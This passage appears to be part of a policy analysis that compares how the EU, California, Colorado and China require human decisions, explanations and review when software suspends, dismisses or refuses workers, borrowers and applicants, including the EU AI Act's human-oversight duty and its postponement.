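The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, names the decisions that software may not make, which avoids much of this argument. Only a human may restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, end the contract, or make any other equally harmful decision. The Romanian news site Financiarul explains in *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii* that the program cannot decide alone when a driver risks losing access to the account. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

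The rule covers short suspensions as well as dismissals, which will be a burden for platforms. Suppose that Uber's software suspects at 2 a.m. that a stranger is using a driver's account. An automatic block protects passengers at once, while a block that needs an employee's decision may come an hour later. A platform can solve this by paying staff to work at night. The drivers in the French complaint show why lawmakers thought the cost justified, since a driver blocked for a week loses a week's income even if the company later admits a mistake.

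Software may still assign jobs and calculate pay, but the worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took *or supported*, and can ask a person to review decisions that significantly affect her. The platform has two weeks to reply. If it suspends her or refuses to pay her, it must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The word "supported" resolves Metikoš's objection, because a driver would have the same right to an explanation whether or not Uber had interviewed her. The Consumer Credit Directive's phrase "involves automated processing" has the same effect for borrowers.

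The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision, and a platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. However, the directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision, so an employee who approves 200 suspensions an hour might seem to satisfy it. National courts could follow the Amsterdam court and ask for proof that the employee influenced the decision.

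According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive also bars platforms from monitoring workers' private conversations, tracking them off duty or predicting whether they will join a union, and requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. The directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Its rules on human decisions and review also protect genuinely self-employed people, so a driver can rely on them without first winning a dispute about employment status.

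Four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten other governments had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

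The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. A courier in Berlin whom an app suspends in December 2026 still has to rely on Article 22, and may have to argue about whether a person really made the decision. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

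In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute worries more about what some governments will put in their laws than about the missed deadline, which does not alarm her much, particularly in countries with recent or coming elections. She says the Czech Republic might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other sectors.

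### Amazon's letter and California's answer

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects American workers' right to organise, about a worker who alleged that the company had dismissed them from a Baltimore warehouse in retaliation. The lawyer said that the worker had missed productivity targets, and that Amazon's system tracked each person's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at that warehouse for low productivity in little more than a year. When the technology site The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon said that managers could override the system.

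Amazon's lawyer used the absence of a supervisor as a defence, arguing that a program that measures only output cannot resent a worker for organising. This is the American trust in automation that Jones described, applied to dismissal. The argument has some force, but managers had chosen the targets and penalties. If they could override the system, the worker's protection depended on whether a manager took the trouble to do so.

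California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when it disciplines or dismisses someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

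The reviewer can corroborate the decision with data the system collected or used, or with other material such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. Allowing either kind of evidence is a serious weakness, because the reviewer can rely on the system's data alone. Suppose a warehouse requires 300 scans an hour and the software recommends dismissing a woman who averages 240. A reviewer who opens the scan log will find 240 and can report that the data support the software. The log does not show that her conveyor belt stopped for 12 minutes every hour and that she worked at the required speed whenever she had parcels to scan. Michigan's fraud examiners had the same difficulty.

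An employer that relied primarily on a system for a decision must tell the employee so in a separate notice in plain language, state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output, and name somebody to contact. She can then request a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. She has no right to appeal to a second reviewer or, unlike a refused borrower, to be given the reasons for the decision.

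The employee is in a better position in a legal dispute than Mendyk was in Michigan. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the Act does not define "primarily", and an employer that considers its reliance secondary will not send a notice, so the employee may never suspect that she has a case.

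The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, which does not expressly let employees sue on their own behalf. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If Amazon had dismissed 300 people unlawfully, with one violation each, it would have owed $150,000 in civil penalties, and a court could also have awarded punitive damages.

### What California dropped

The legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes. SB 7 would have required employers to warn workers in advance about systems likely to affect them. Newsom objected to its broad notice requirements, which would have applied even to businesses that used harmless tools. Under SB 947, an employer notifies workers only after disciplining or dismissing them, and only if it relied primarily on the software.

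SB 7 also covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, whereas SB 947 protects employees. Since a 2020 ballot measure, California law has treated most app-based drivers as contractors, so SB 947 probably does not help the American counterparts of the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam. It still uses the word "deactivation" in one clause on the burden of proof, apparently as a leftover.

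Lawmakers narrowed the new bill further after its introduction in February 2026. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said the bill would require "independent verification" and ban systems that use personal information to predict what workers will do. The final text requires only corroboration. It forbids employers to predict that a worker will exercise her legal rights and punish her for it, but does not otherwise restrict prediction.

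Unions can also opt out of the Act through a collective agreement that clearly waives it, sets wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A warehouse union could use this to win stronger protection, such as an independent arbitrator or a limit on how the employer sets targets. But the Act does not specify how much protection the agreement must provide, so a weak union could accept less than the law gives other workers. Large businesses remain subject to California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

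### Delivery times in China

Chinese rules on platform work responded to a different complaint, about the delivery targets that software set. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a report on food delivery riders "trapped in the system". The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders met the targets by running red lights and riding against the traffic, and their faster times contributed to the software setting even shorter targets. Having an employee review each fine for lateness would have done little to help, because the riders really were late.

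In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other bodies issued guidance on food delivery. Under the guidance, platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. They should "take the middle" when setting the expected number of orders and the on-time rate, and relax delivery times where appropriate. If riders take between 24 and 44 minutes on a route, a target of 24 minutes would make almost all of them late. A target at the median would still make about half of them late, so relaxing delivery times matters as much as taking the middle.

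Eight bodies, including the labour ministry and the Supreme People's Court, issued broader guidance on platform workers the same month. Under the guidance, a platform should listen to a trade union or workers' representatives before it sets or changes its rules and algorithms on joining and leaving the platform, assigning orders, pay, working time or penalties, and then publish the result. It should also have a complaints procedure that deals with workers' objections promptly and fairly. A rider can therefore complain if the platform closes their account, but the guidance does not require a person to make the decision to close it.

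Both documents are policy guidance and contain no penalties of their own. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms made part of this guidance binding by requiring platforms that dispatch workers to protect their pay and rest. In February 2024 the labour ministry published further guidance, under which platforms should temporarily stop sending orders to riders who have worked too long and should announce rule changes at least seven days ahead. The campaign against harmful algorithms that began in November 2024 also dealt with delivery times. Soon afterwards Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, promised to phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025 and to log riders off after 12 hours.

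Meituan's promise suggests that official pressure can change the working day of millions of riders faster than lawsuits could. It is harder to know whether the targets are now reasonable, because the platforms hold the data on how long deliveries take, and riders have no right to have the time allowed for a particular order checked against that data.

### The Hangzhou ruling

The best-known Chinese ruling on AI at work concerned an employee who was replaced by software rather than assessed by it. According to Daily FT's *Chinese Court rules firms can’t lay off workers because of AI* (2026), a man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan a month. He improved the output of AI systems and filtered sensitive content until large language models took over the work. The company then offered him a lower position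 and dismissed him when he refused it.

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that adopting AI was not such a change (Tech Newsday, *Chinese court blocks companies from firing workers to replace them with AI*, 2026). The court added in a statement of 28 April 2026, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the company was not downsizing or in financial difficulty. It upheld a lower court's ruling for the worker, Zhou. eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* puts his compensation at more than 260,000 yuan, or over ten months of his old salary.

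An arbitration panel in Beijing had reasoned the same way the year before about a worker who mapped data. The panel found that switching to AI was a business choice and that the company had shifted the cost of it to the employee, according to NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case in a set of "typical cases", which other courts may follow but do not have to. The central government was urging industries to adopt AI at the time, and legal scholars welcomed the ruling as a reassuring signal, according to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Employers can still automate, and can still dismiss people on other legal grounds.

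The Hangzhou court's reasoning does not depend on who chose Zhou for dismissal. The company would presumably have lost whether a program picked his name from a staff list or a manager chose him after careful thought. The ruling also does not prevent an employer with a lawful ground for redundancies from using software to select who goes. An employee could try to invoke the right to refuse in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, but the court did not have to consider it.

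### The same workers under other laws

In California Zhou would probably have lost. Most American employers may dismiss people without giving a reason, and SB 947 applies when software helps to decide on a dismissal, not when a manager decides to replace someone with software. Article 22 of the GDPR would not have helped him either. In Germany he could have relied on ordinary dismissal law, but German courts generally accept an employer's decision to abolish a job and mainly ask whether the employer had another suitable post. Other European statutes do protect workers' livelihoods, so Zhou's case does not show that only China cares about keeping people in work.

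The Amazon worker might have done better in China than under California's new law. The Supreme People's Court has held since 2013, in a guiding case that also came from Hangzhou, that coming last in a performance ranking does not by itself prove that an employee is incompetent. Even an employer that can prove incompetence must offer training or another post before dismissing the employee. These rules apply whether a supervisor or a program does the ranking. They protect the warehouse worker with the faulty conveyor belt better than a reviewer who only rereads the scan log.

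Uber's drivers would have fared worse in China. A driver in Amsterdam can insist on a real human decision without being an employee, but Chinese dismissal law protects only employees, and platforms usually don't classify riders and drivers that way. In guiding cases published in December 2024, the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to look at how far a platform controls the work, and some riders have won employee status this way. Others have to rely on the guidance, the platform's complaints procedure or the largely untested right to refuse automated decisions.

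All three systems give workers' representatives some influence over algorithmic management, but the kind of influence differs. A Californian union can bargain over it and call a strike if talks fail. The European directive requires platforms to consult representatives but not to obtain their agreement. In China the only legal unions belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. The food-delivery platform Ele.me signed a nationwide collective agreement for its riders in 2023, but riders who think its delivery times are too short cannot form an independent union to negotiate longer ones.

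## Colorado's AI law and California's rules on automated decisions

California's new dismissal law, SB 947, does not protect people whom software turns down for a flat, a college place or a loan. Colorado tried to protect all of these people with one statute, Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It was the country's first comprehensive state AI law, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog on data privacy. The statute included an appeal to a human but never took effect. Its replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, offers human review only where the cost is reasonable.

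### The law that never took effect

The 2024 Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made or substantially contributed to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers of these systems and companies that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, so a company might be responsible for a system that refused Black applicants more often than others, even if nobody had intended it. Companies that used a high-risk system also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year.

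A company that rejected someone also had to give her the principal reasons and a chance to correct wrong data. It had to let her appeal, with human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal would harm her interests, for instance by delaying urgent care. Technical feasibility is an odd condition, because a person can nearly always read a file. The Act did not define human review, so a company could have tried to comply by having a clerk spend 30 seconds on each appeal.

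Many technology companies said the Act would drive businesses away from Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the Act. The legislature first postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 Polis published a proposal that dropped the bias audits and relied mainly on notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Legislators passed a rewrite at the end of their session, and Polis signed it as SB 26-189 on 14 May.

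Colorado's new law does not require risk management programmes or annual impact assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The criticism is fair, because a refused applicant sees only her own case and the annual assessments would have produced evidence about other people's. Companies do remain liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and a developer can no longer use a contract to pass its own liability for discrimination to a customer.

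### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies whenever a company uses "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) to materially influence a consequential decision. A tool does this if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

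An employer might receive 400 applications for one job, use software to rank them, and have a manager interview the top 20 and hire one. The manager makes the final choice, but the ranking determines which 380 applicants never get an interview. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) uses a similar example to warn employers that a manager's final decision does not take the process outside the law. Colorado's law therefore does not depend on whether a decision was solely automated, a question that has caused much litigation in Europe.

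Colorado's law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but it has many exemptions. Most health-care providers are exempt except as employers, and insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules automatically comply. The law also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, and its employment rules cover only employer-employee relationships. A Colorado driver in the position of the Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam would probably fall outside the law for both reasons.

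Public benefits are also on the list, but the Colorado Department of Law thinks the law does not apply to state and local governments. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department encourages them to comply voluntarily. If the department is right, a Colorado agency could repeat what Michigan did with MiDAS without breaking this law.

### What a refused person can ask for

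A company must announce that it uses such a tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a much worse price that limits someone's access, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what was decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell the person how to use their rights and how to get more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the sources of their data. A lender can rely on the federal adverse action notice if it adds whatever else Colorado requires.

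She can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate data, though not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision, which SB 26-189 defines much more fully than the 2024 Act. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the task;
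- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

These conditions address most of the failures in the Michigan and Dutch benefit cases. Colorado also requires a tool's developer to give its customers instructions for human review. These instructions should help a lender's employee who sees only a bureau's score, although the law does not require anyone to reveal trade secrets.

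The weakness is the phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable". It lets a company decline to review a decision at all, and the statute does not define when. The department's rules are meant to limit this discretion. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines must support the refusal with specific evidence.

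According to Mondaq, the draft of 6 October also presumes that a review is reasonable if a decision seriously and permanently deprives someone of a necessity such as food or shelter. A company can rebut this presumption by showing that review is impossible or could not change the outcome. A landlord with a fixed cut-off score could then claim that review would never help an applicant below it. The landlord's own cut-off should not be enough to rebut the presumption, because the law requires a reviewer who can override the decision.

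Time may be a bigger problem than cost. The October draft gave a company 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. A borrower who was refused can still use a loan six weeks later, but a landlord will probably have let the flat to somebody else. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft required companies to pause an adverse outcome where possible while they corrected data. The pause would help only people whose data were wrong.

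AFSA (2026), the trade association for consumer lenders, argues that lenders cannot responsibly build a review process with trained staff and access to primary evidence within weeks, and asks for nine to twelve months. This is a reasonable request for a small lender, but less so for a large one that already lets employees reconsider refusals. Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC testified that many of the draft provisions would let companies continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

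The department published its first draft on 11 August 2026, held a hearing on 26 October and adopted the rules on 19 November. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and would become final 20 days after publication.

### California's narrower definition

California's rules also bind companies from 1 January 2027, but they apply only to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them under the state's consumer privacy law. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency removed those tools in 2025 after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom.

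A tool substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The test closely resembles the European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, though in California it is part of a binding regulation.

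When California's rules apply, they give people more rights than Colorado's law does. Before using the tool, the business must explain how it works, which kinds of data affect the output and what other process it will use to make decisions about people who opt out. The business can skip the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. It does not have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal when it uses the tool solely to assess how well someone would perform in a job or on a course, as long as the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay.

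| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses and non-profits of any size | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue |
| What brings a tool under the rules | Its output affects the outcome as more than a trivial factor | Its output replaces a human decision |
| Notice in advance | A public notice that the company uses the tool | A detailed notice, including the right to opt out |
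| Human participation | Review on request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out beforehand or appeal afterwards, with exceptions |
| Correcting data | Express right after an adverse outcome | Only through the general privacy law |
| Who enforces | The attorney general alone | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

Under California's rules, the ranking by the employer with 400 applicants probably replaced a human decision for the 380 people whose applications nobody read. They would be entitled to notice and could ask how the tool had processed their data, but the hiring exception could leave them without an opt-out or an appeal. In Colorado each of them could request a human review, and an employer that refused would have to show why the review was not commercially reasonable.

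Both states' rules cover lending, but Colorado gives refused loan applicants more protection because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank knows about an applicant. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers kinds of data that California's rules leave out, and predicts that the Colorado rules will therefore influence AI policy more widely. California gives app-based drivers more protection because its rules cover independent contractors as well as employees. A large platform that lets software close a driver's account would have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person.

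### Can a company avoid the rules by adding a reviewer?

In California, a company can avoid some duties under the rules on automated decisions by having a person genuinely review the software's output. If a property company has an employee check every application before the software's refusals go out, it is no longer using the software to replace a human decision, so it does not owe applicants notice, an opt-out or an appeal under these rules.

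The three conditions exclude the most obvious sham reviews. A clerk who presses "confirm" on every refusal has not analysed anything. The Dutch officials who didn't know the reason for a high score could not have interpreted it, and Michigan's examiners lacked real authority to depart from the logic trees. The conditions also require a reviewer to weigh other relevant information, whereas SB 947 lets her rely on the system's own data alone.

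Genuine review also takes more time than handling appeals. Suppose the property company receives 1,000 applications and refuses 700. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each application needs about 167 hours. If the software decides instead and 5 per cent of the people refused appeal, spending half an hour on each of the 35 appeals takes 17.5 hours. Adding a reviewer who meets the conditions would therefore save the company little, which may tempt it to add one who does not and claim that she does.

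People outside a company are unlikely to notice if it wrongly considers itself exempt because, as under SB 947, an exempt business sends no notice, so an applicant has no reason to complain. The three conditions don't set a minimum rate at which reviewers must disagree with the software, so the privacy agency would have to examine the company's review records, much as European regulators do when they apply Article 22. Without such checks, the conditions will mostly restrain companies that already take them seriously.

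Under Colorado's law, by contrast, a company remains covered even if a person reviews every output before the final decision, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The October draft presumed material influence when a decision-maker saw a score, ranking or similar output and the decision matched it. In an example from National Law Review, a promotion tool scores candidates, and the presumption applies even if the manager also interviews all of them and reads their files.

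A company could rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker had not consulted the output, or had independently analysed substantial primary evidence and had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. This gives employers a reason to have managers write down their decisions before opening the score. Doing so provides good evidence that the score did not influence the decision, and also makes managers less likely to be anchored by it.

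Business groups object to the presumption. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, contrasts Colorado's threshold with California's much higher one. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. He adds that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

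The first part of Crenshaw's argument is statistically right. Suppose a tool and a manager each independently refuse 30 of 100 applicants. On average they will still agree on 58 of them, 49 acceptances and 9 refusals, so agreement in a single case is weak evidence of influence. But only the company has the records that would show how the manager reached her decision. Falling under the law also isn't a penalty for the company, since the main consequences are a notice and a possible review.

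His point about incentives is stronger. A company that carefully involves a person at the start is exempt from California's rules, but in Colorado it may pay for that involvement and still have to review the decision again. The October draft reduced the problem by accepting independent analysis as rebuttal evidence. But under California's approach, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person refused after a careful but mistaken review loses her right to an appeal.

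Colorado's law leaves a different gap because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A language model that condenses a 40-page loan file into one page produces no score, but if it mentions two late payments and leaves out the hospital stay that caused them, it may influence the loan officer as much as a low score would. The company would then argue that it had used the model only to summarise. The courts or the department will probably have to decide whether the exclusion still applies when a summary slants the file.

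### Washington against the states

While Colorado was rewriting its law, the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, it also made states with "onerous" AI rules ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 Act in particular, on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

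A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court or Congress to act. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists six constitutional claims, including free speech, due process and equal protection. xAI alleged that the Act would make developers abandon the search for truth in favour of Colorado's views on racial justice. It noted that the Act exempted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

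The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that companies required to monitor their systems for disparities between groups will adjust them by race or sex to remove the disparities, even though no court has found anything unlawful. Two days earlier, the CFPB had published its rule removing disparate impact from credit law, so the department's position was part of a wider policy.

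The federal argument has some merit, since equalising one kind of error between groups can make a score less accurate for some of them, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. But the argument concerns the duty to prevent discrimination, which SB 26-189 has since removed. It gives no reason to object to a plain-language notice or a human reviewer. xAI could still challenge the duty to provide documentation as compelled speech, but that would be a different and narrower case.

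The lawsuit has nevertheless suspended the new law's enforcement before it starts. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court for a pause while the legislature worked on the rewrite. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April bars him from starting any enforcement or investigation, against xAI or anyone else, under the 2024 Act or any law replacing it in that legislative session. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

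This does more than delay enforcement. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, Weiser's office could never act on a violation committed on 10 March. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request, so the deadline would be 17 December 2026 if the period runs from 19 November. The order does not cover the case where xAI files nothing, so Colorado would probably have to ask the court to lift it.

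Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, and consumers cannot sue under it. Someone refused a flat in January 2027 will therefore have a right to a notice and perhaps a review, but no remedy under this law if the landlord ignores that right. Even without the court order, enforcement would be modest. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the year to June 2027, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time post. Until 2030, the department must also give most companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing them, if it thinks correction is possible.

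On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. Even if it has that power, a policy statement does not bind courts.

### What Congress might override

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower measure that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a version of the measure as the FRONTIER Act.

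The bill would affect the rules in this section very little. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rules for companies that use AI would survive, so an employer or landlord would still have to follow Colorado's and California's rules. The main doubt is whether Colorado's requirement that developers document their tools' risks would count as risk transparency. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill.

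Industry wants more than this. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a panel held on 1 December. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Alan Butler, head of EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad pre-emption and called three years "a lifetime in AI".

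Schruers's complaint has some merit for automated decisions, because a company operating in both Colorado and California has to apply two definitions and send two sets of notices. It could meet much of what both states require by telling everyone about the tool and offering everyone it refuses a qualified human reviewer. That would cost more than complying with either state's rules alone, but neither state forbids what the other requires.

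Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A broad federal ban on state AI rules is now less likely, and the xAI lawsuit is the more immediate threat to Colorado's law.

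## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight, and experiments that test it

Colorado and California judge human reviewers by their training, information and authority, and mostly leave it to the company using the software to provide all three. The EU's AI Act also places duties on the company that builds the software. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include those that score borrowers, sort job applications or help to decide benefit claims. The European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

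Lawmakers have postponed the duty of human oversight until December 2027 at the earliest. Researchers have tested whether people in an overseer's role notice and correct software's mistakes. The results depend heavily on how the software presents its advice.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition of the text, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

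- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A provider of credit-scoring software could design it to show the loan officer which facts lowered a score, flag applicants who differ from those in the training data, and make rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

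Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person had real influence on a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether she was equipped to have it. In the case of the qualified loan officer described earlier, who has not departed from the score in three years, a regulator applying Article 22 has to work out whether she gave any of those files real thought. Under Article 14, an inspector can check before the bank refuses anyone whether she understands the score's limits, can see the evidence and can overrule the system.

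It is easier to check whether an officer is able to oversee a system than whether she influences its decisions, but a capable officer may still approve everything. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a bank could satisfy the AI Act and still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the final decision draws on the score. An officer who both approves each refusal and supervises the system also has conflicting roles, since she has to check a process that includes her own approvals. Baum and Laux argue that designers must deal with this conflict rather than leave it to the officer.

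Article 14 gives a refused loan applicant no right that she can claim herself. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act combines the protection of fundamental rights with product safety law, which puts its duties mainly on manufacturers. She benefits if the oversight duty improves her bank's system, but she has to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive to have a person hear her case.

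### Two people for a biometric match

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, according to Recital 73 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is that an incorrect match has serious consequences. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

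The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who knows the first one's decision may follow it. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches. If a colleague with the same error rate checks the same matches independently, both will wrongly confirm only one on average. If the colleague always follows the first reviewer's confirmation, all 10 errors remain. Even careful reviewers may make the same mistake when two faces are alike, so the number of shared errors will usually be between one and 10. Uber also required two employees to agree before it closed a driver's account, but this did not persuade the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that their review was meaningful.

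The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception is wide, because police forces and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems. It also lets governments remove the safeguard where mistakes would do the most harm, since a false match can lead officers to arrest someone or turn them away.

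### The postponement

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed it. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation is a companion to the bill that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

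The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities. This is a partly fair reason, since a provider without a standard has little guidance on what "effectively overseen" means for its product. But the postponement also brings more systems under a grace period. The high-risk rules will apply to a system marketed before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

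The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Companies that provide or use AI had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement for competent and trained overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it is also delayed.

### Can a law make people doubt a machine?

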